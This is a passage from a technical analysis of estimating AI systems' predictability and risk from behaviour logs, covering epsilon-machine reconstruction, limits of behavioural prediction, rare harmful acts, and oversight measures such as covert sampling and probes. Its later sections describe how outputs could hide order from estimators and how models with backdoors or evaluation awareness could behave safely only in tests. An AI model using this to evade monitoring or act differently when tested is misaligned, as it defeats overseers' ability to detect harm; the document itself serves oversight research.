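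Next, the analyst rebuilds the machine within each part, using the same categories, L and α. In the two-halves example, C_μ falls to 0 in both halves, which shows that all the apparent memory came from the change. Comparing early and late steps of sessions this way can reveal a system that adapts during a session. TraceToChain's test for hidden differences between runs can show whether one part still mixes several processes.

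Shuffling then helps to locate any memory that remains. Shuffling the symbols within each session preserves that session's mix of outputs but not their order. If the real log's C_μ is no higher than those of the shuffled logs, there is no evidence of memory within sessions. Shuffling the order of whole sessions tests for updates and drift. C_μ is a poor statistic for this test when sessions are long, because reordering them changes only the few histories that cross a session boundary. The average difference in refusal rate between neighbouring sessions is more sensitive, because drift makes neighbouring sessions more alike than they would be in a random order.

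The last check is to forecast later data. A machine built from the first half of the two-halves log has an expected log loss of 0.469 bits, but its actual loss on the second half is 3.00 bits. This check can miss a change that the training data already contains. If the system keeps answering "yes" with probability 0.1, the L = 1 machine built from both halves has a log loss of 0.680 bits on new answers, which matches its expected loss. A machine built only from the second half would have a loss of 0.469 bits. The analyst should therefore also compare the full machine with one built from recent data alone. Assigning entries to the training and test sets at random would hide the change, because both sets would contain both kinds of behaviour.

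### What splitting costs

Splitting a log of N steps into m equal parts reduces the average number of observations per cell to

N / (m k^(L+1)).

Splitting a record into m equal parts and analysing each separately shortens the longest usable history by about log m / log k symbols, where k is the number of categories. An agent's log with 100,000 steps and 25 categories averages 6.4 observations per cell at history length L = 2. If the log covers ten releases of equal length, each release averages only 0.64, so the analyst has to use L = 1, which gives 16 per cell. With six categories, the same split reduces the longest usable L from 4 to 3.

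Short parts also bias the estimate of h_μ. In a session of 20 yes-or-no answers, the estimated entropy is about 0.036 bits too low on average, even for a memoryless system. Averaging over a thousand sessions doesn't remove the bias, because it is the same in each.

An analyst can recover some of the lost data by merging parts that don't differ significantly, or by using the same states for all parts and estimating only the probabilities separately. But when the parts are small, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they are the same. If a system says "yes" 45 times out of 50 in one part and 40 times out of 50 in another, the difference isn't significant (χ² = 1.96), although the underlying rates could easily be 0.9 and 0.8. For many logs, the best compromise is to split at known updates, count histories only within sessions, and report h_μ for each version. C_μ needs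 more data, so the analyst may be able to estimate it only for the longest-lived versions.

### Conditions that are absent from the log

Even a stationary log shows only how the system behaves in the conditions it covers. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how far an agent's behaviour in one environment determines its decisions in another. They assume that the agent always chooses the decision that is best according to its internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment. They also assume that the observer knows the exact probabilities of all recorded events, including how well each decision turned out.

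Suppose someone now forces a condition z to hold everywhere. In the simplest case, each decision either succeeds or fails and the agent sees nothing else that bears on its choice. The observer can then rule out decision B exactly when, for some other decision A,

Pr(z and success | A) + Pr(z and failure | B) − 1 > 0.

The left side is the smallest advantage that the agent could expect A to have over B.

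Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the record, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. Among these patients, treatment A always works and treatment B works half the time. Another drug will now give every patient that level. The formula gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out that the AI will choose B, even though A worked better for these patients in the record. Patients who had the level naturally may differ in hidden ways from those who get it from the drug. In the AI's model, A's success could depend on those differences, and the model would still fit the record perfectly.

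The sum of the two probabilities can't exceed Pr(z | A) + Pr(z | B). If the treatment doesn't affect whether z holds, the observer can therefore rule something out only if z holds in more than half of the record. For example, if z holds in 90% of cases, and in those cases A works 95% of the time and B works 20% of the time, the left side is 0.855 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.575. The observer can then rule out B. If z never occurs in the record, the left side is −1, the same as with no record.

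Records from several environments can narrow the range of possible decisions. Data from the new environment can help too. In the medical example, though, knowing how common the blood pressure level is among a new group of patients did not rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision if the agent learns that something has changed but the observer doesn't know how it changed.

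The assumptions make the observer's task easier than it may be in practice. A language model may not maximise any fixed measure of success, and if it does, the operator may not know which one. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the medical AI's model of the original environment to be slightly wrong, the lower limit fell from −0.4 to −0.55. A longer log would not improve these limits, because they are already calculated from exact probabilities.

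An epsilon-machine reconstructed from the log can't show how predictable the next model version will be, because the log contains none of that version's outputs, just as it contains no responses to inputs that nobody has sent. An operator who wants to know has to test the new version first.

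## Outputs shaped to mislead the estimate

A reconstruction can go wrong even if the log is long and the system never changes, because a finite estimate misses some kinds of order and danger. Logging accidents, side effects of training or deliberate design can produce outputs that cause this. The estimator fails in the same way in each case, so studying abstract processes is enough to find its limits.

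### Order that a short history does not reveal

The exclusive-or process, introduced earlier, produces two fair coin tosses and then a symbol recording whether they differed. Its h_μ is 0.667 bits and its C_μ is 2.25 bits, but any two of its symbols, however far apart, are independent of each other. With L = 1, CSSR therefore returns the machine of a fair coin, with an h_μ of 1 bit and a C_μ of 0.

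Other methods that rely on pairs also fail. The power spectrum, a standard tool for finding rhythms in a signal, depends only on correlations between pairs. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) shows that this process's power spectrum looks like that of white noise. Replaying logs on Cho and colleagues' machines has the same weakness, because any run made of the usual pairs passes.

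Two symbols of history help only a little, because the forecaster doesn't know where each group of three begins. The next symbol has a 1/3 chance of being the determined one, so it matches the exclusive-or of the last two with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The table gives the uncertainty for longer histories, calculated from exact probabilities.

| L | Apparent h_μ (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
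| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.864 |
| 5 | 0.833 |
| No limit | 0.667 |

At L = 5, the estimate still misses half of the hidden order. According to Crutchfield and Feldman's fit, the excess shrinks by about 19% with each further symbol. Bringing it below 0.01 bits would take a history of about 19 symbols and a table of counts with about a million cells. The excess shrinks slowly because a forecaster has to work out where the groups of three begin. *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) counts 36 causal states for this process, 31 of which are transient states that the forecaster passes through while doing this. After five symbols, the forecaster can be certain of its place in the group only a quarter of the time.

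Even with longer histories, no fixed length is enough for every machine. Wieczyński proves that for every m there are two different machines that both give every block of m symbols the same probability as a fair coin would, and that first differ from each other in blocks of m + 1. In both, the next symbol tends to repeat the one m steps earlier. If someone can guarantee, from something other than the log, that the machine has at most N states, then 2N − 1 symbols are enough by the older bound mentioned earlier. That is nine symbols for the exclusive-or process and 199 for a machine with a hundred states.

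### How much memory it takes to hide order

If g bits per symbol of a process's order stay hidden from every history of up to L symbols, the bound on h(L) − h_μ derived earlier implies that its E is at least g(L + 1), or about gL bits. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* describes E as the least memory that any mechanism generating the process must carry, so hiding order this way requires at least that much memory.

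A system needs little memory to make predictable output look random. One example is a repeating binary sequence that contains every block of L + 1 symbols exactly once per cycle. Given any history of up to L symbols, the next symbol looks like a fair coin toss, although the sequence is completely predictable and its h_μ is 0. Its period is 2^(L+1), and the E of a periodic sequence is the base-2 logarithm of its period, so E is L + 1 bits, the minimum needed for this effect. For L = 20, that is 21 bits.

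This memory requirement is unlikely to constrain a large model. The relevant memory is what the system carries forward from one step to the next, such as its context and any notes it keeps, because E measures how much information past outputs give about future ones. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the "terabytes of information" that frontier models have encoded, but a deployed model's weights usually stay the same between steps, so they are the wrong comparison. At the earlier figure of about 16,600 bits for a context of 1,000 tokens, two tokens are enough for L = 20, and the whole context can hide half a bit per symbol from histories of about 33,000 symbols. The logs discussed earlier support histories of perhaps two to seven symbols.

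In practice, a system with an ordinary context therefore has enough memory to hide order in its outputs, though this is no evidence that it does so. The bound matters more for a system that starts every step afresh and receives nothing from earlier steps, because its E is 0 if its inputs are also independent. An operator can move a system towards that case by clearing its memory between tasks. This removes dependence between tasks but not within them, and makes the system less useful for long projects.

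### Pseudorandom outputs

The bound limits how much information a process can hide, but not how hard that information is to find. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do.

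Suppose a generator turns a seed of k bits into n bits of output. The Shannon entropy of the output is only k, because the seed determines everything. Finzi and colleagues prove that its entropy for a polynomial-time observer is at least

n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the negligible advantage. A million bits from a 256-bit seed contain 0.000256 bits of entropy per symbol, yet an observer without the seed faces almost 1 bit. Finzi and colleagues also prove that such an observer can extract almost no structure from the string. CSSR would probably return a single state.

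If the generator's whole internal state fits in 256 bits, E is at most 256 bits. A history of 2,560 symbols would leave an ideal forecaster with at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. But the table of counts for histories of that length would have 2^2561 cells, and if the generator is secure, no efficient shortcut exists.

Pseudorandom outputs aren't necessarily suspicious. JAX, a software library for machine learning, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. If a language model uses such numbers to sample its tokens, someone with the seed, the weights and the inputs could in principle predict every output. A high h_μ therefore means that the analyst couldn't predict the outputs from the log, though someone else still might.

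An operator with access to the seed can test whether the irregular part of the output comes from the sampler by rerunning the system on the same inputs with a new seed. If that part stays the same, something else in the system or its inputs must produce it, but the test doesn't identify what. The test also requires software that gives the same output whenever the seed and inputs are the same.

### Small machines that are hard to learn

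Predictable structure can be hard to find even when the epsilon-machine is small. One example is a process that repeatedly emits 100 fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, followed by a check symbol. The check symbol records whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions was odd or even, and it is wrong 10% of the time. The epsilon-machine has at most about 200 states, because a forecaster who knows the secret positions needs to track only the place in the cycle and whether the count so far is odd or even.

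Finding the secret positions is the problem of learning parity with noise. According to *Algorithmic Polarization for Hidden Markov Models* (2018), the number of samples needed to determine them grows in proportion to the number of positions, so a few hundred cycles should contain enough information. But there are about 10^30 possible sets of positions, and no known polynomial-time algorithm finds the right one. If none exists, no efficient method can compress every unknown Markov source to near its entropy rate from a reasonable number of samples. The difficulty therefore affects estimates of h_μ as well as C_μ.

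*Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* shows that four hidden states at each position are enough to make a hidden Markov model hard to learn, if noisy parity is hard. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) proves a hardness result for finite automata from a different assumption, and notes that such a result also follows if the RSA cryptosystem is secure.

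These results concern the worst case, and the difficulty grows with the size of the machine. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) leaves open whether a comparable barrier exists when the number of hidden states is fixed. The average effect of the check symbol is also small. Knowing the secret positions reduces the uncertainty about it from 1 bit to 0.469, or only 0.005 bits per symbol over the 101-symbol cycle. But the whole reduction occurs at one step, where a forecaster who knows the positions is right 90% of the time and everyone else can only guess.

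Choosing the inputs can make this problem easy. Suppose an analyst can fix the first 100 symbols and draw the check symbol repeatedly. The majority of 21 draws gives the usual value for that string, with about a one in a million chance of error. The analyst then changes one symbol at a time, and if the usual value flips, that position is in the secret set. This takes 101 strings and about 2,100 draws, instead of a search through 10^30 sets. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) proves that noisy parity meets its general conditions for efficient learning from such draws, and *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes that queries allow better algorithms than passive samples do in many learning problems.

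For a language model, the equivalent is to write the earlier part of a conversation, including the model's own replies, and sample the next output many times. An ordinary log can't replace this experiment because it rarely contains the same long history twice. Even choosing the inputs may not reveal a pattern, because cryptographers can build functions whose outputs look random to someone who picks every input. These functions rest on the same assumptions as pseudorandom generators.

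### Order that comes from padding

Outputs can also appear more predictable than the choices behind them. Suppose the log records nine constant symbols, such as status messages, after each random binary choice a system makes. The entropy rate falls from 1 bit to 0.1 bits per symbol, although the choices are as random as before. C_μ rises from 0 to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, because a forecaster has to know how far away the next choice is. A reader who saw only these numbers might conclude that the system is highly regular and has substantial memory.

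Random filler makes a system look less predictable than its choices are. If a system always makes the same choice but surrounds it with nine random symbols, its h_μ is 0.9 bits per symbol.

| Record | h_μ (bits per symbol) | C_μ (bits) | Uncertainty per decision (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random choice with nine constant symbols | 0.1 | 3.32 | 1 |
| Constant choice with nine random symbols | 0.9 | 3.32 | 0 |

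The last column is the better number to report. As with the environment's replies in agents' logs, the analyst leaves the filler out of the average log loss but should keep it in the history, because it may contain clues about the next decision. Entropy per task is another option, since adding fully predictable symbols doesn't change the total.

Somebody still has to decide which steps count as decisions. Tool calls that change files or spend money clearly do, but a status message could matter too if a user acts on it. Choosing the list before calculating any rates prevents the analyst from picking whichever list gives the most flattering result, though the list may still omit steps that can do harm.

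### Rare acts

Even the uncertainty per decision is an average, so a rare act barely affects it. If a system does something harmful with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step and otherwise behaves the same way every time, its entropy rate is

0.0001 × log₂(10,000) + 0.9999 × log₂(1/0.9999) ≈ 0.0015 bits.

Sampling error hides an amount this small. In a log of 10,000 independent answers from a system that says "yes" 90% of the time, chance moves the estimate of h_μ by about 0.01 bits. CSSR can't detect the act either, because the log would contain only about one example of it.

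A log with no examples is also weak evidence. If the probability of the act at each step is p, the probability of n clean steps in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 10,000 clean steps show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system that takes a million steps a day could still perform the act about 300 times a day. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the same calculation in reverse to show that finding at least one example of a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,996 independent queries for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

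Steps in an agent's log are rarely independent, which weakens the bound further. Suppose the 10,000 steps come from 100 sessions, and some feature of the session determines whether the act occurs in it. The log then contains only 100 independent observations, and the bound is about 3 in 100 sessions.

A system that is predictable on average is therefore not necessarily safe, just as the coding agents stuck in loops were predictable but not reliable. To judge safety, an overseer needs to know how likely each harmful act is and how much harm it would do, and h_μ gives neither. Listing the individual steps with the highest log loss alongside the average helps. If a forecaster gave the rare act its true probability, the log loss at that step would be 13.3 bits, which would stand out clearly. However, this method detects the act only after it has happened.

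Longer logs tighten the bound in proportion to their length, so ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about three million steps without the act. Varying the inputs can require far fewer trials. If a tester can create situations in which the act occurs 1 time in 100, about 300 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it. To convert the result into a rate for ordinary use, the tester must know how often those situations arise. The tester also has to think of the right situations, and not seeing the act in those tested is weak evidence about the others.

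### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Testing relies on the system behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can contain a backdoor, a hidden response to special inputs, that no efficient test of its answers will find. Srivastava, citing earlier work, writes that models can recognise when they are being evaluated and behave safely only then.

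In both cases, a log of tests may never include the condition that changes the behaviour, as with the Z Channel's log of routine requests. If so, neither a larger L nor a longer log of the same kind can reveal the change.

Srivastava proves a lower bound for the case where the condition is rare in tests but more common in use. Let a be the share of test inputs that meet the condition, b the share in use, and c the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs that meet it and inputs that don't. For two systems that behave identically unless the condition holds, the expected error in the estimated risk after n random tests is, in the worse of the two cases, at least

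(bc/4)(1 − a)^n.

Suppose the condition holds for 1 in 10,000 test inputs but 1 in 10 inputs in use, and that it always causes full harm. After 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.023, but the risk in question is either 0 or 0.1.

Varied inputs help by raising a, the chance that a single query meets the condition. They work well if the condition is something a tester might guess, such as a topic or a language. But if the inputs that meet the condition are scattered at random, Srivastava shows that choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. With n queries, the chance that at least one meets the condition is then at most na.

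Another reply is to sample from ordinary use, at random times that the system can't detect. If nothing the system receives depends on whether a step will be sampled, its behaviour can't either. The sampled steps then represent all steps in ordinary use, and a machine built from tests can be checked against the sample. Suppose a system answers "yes" with probability 0.99 in tests and 0.9 in use. The machine's expected log loss is 0.081 bits per answer in tests but 0.677 bits on the sampled steps, and a few hundred steps would normally be enough to detect the difference.

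Sampling outputs in secret doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to catch a rare act, and it can't show how the system would respond to conditions that have not yet arisen. Someone also has to recognise a harmful output in the sample. Outputs may differ between tests and use for innocent reasons, such as harder requests from real users, so the comparison should use similar inputs.

Access to internals avoids the need to wait for a visible act. A probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags a condition, such as the model treating its input as a test. Let γ be the share of real cases that the probe flags, plus the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. Srivastava proves that

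18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

samples from use, and as many from tests, are enough to estimate the risk to within r with a probability of at least 1 − η. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case, γ is 0.8. Estimating the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes about 62,000 samples of each kind.

This formula is of little use for rare acts, because estimating a risk to within 1 in 10,000 would take about 15 billion samples. That many would be enough, but a better analysis might need far fewer. False alarms would still be a problem, because if the condition holds once in 10,000 inputs, the same probe raises more than a thousand false alarms for each real case it finds.

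A probe also has to be trained to recognise the condition, which usually requires examples of it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone with a model's weights can reconstruct a hidden rule the model learned only from labelled examples, if they have as many labelled examples as were used in training. But obtaining representative examples remains an open problem.
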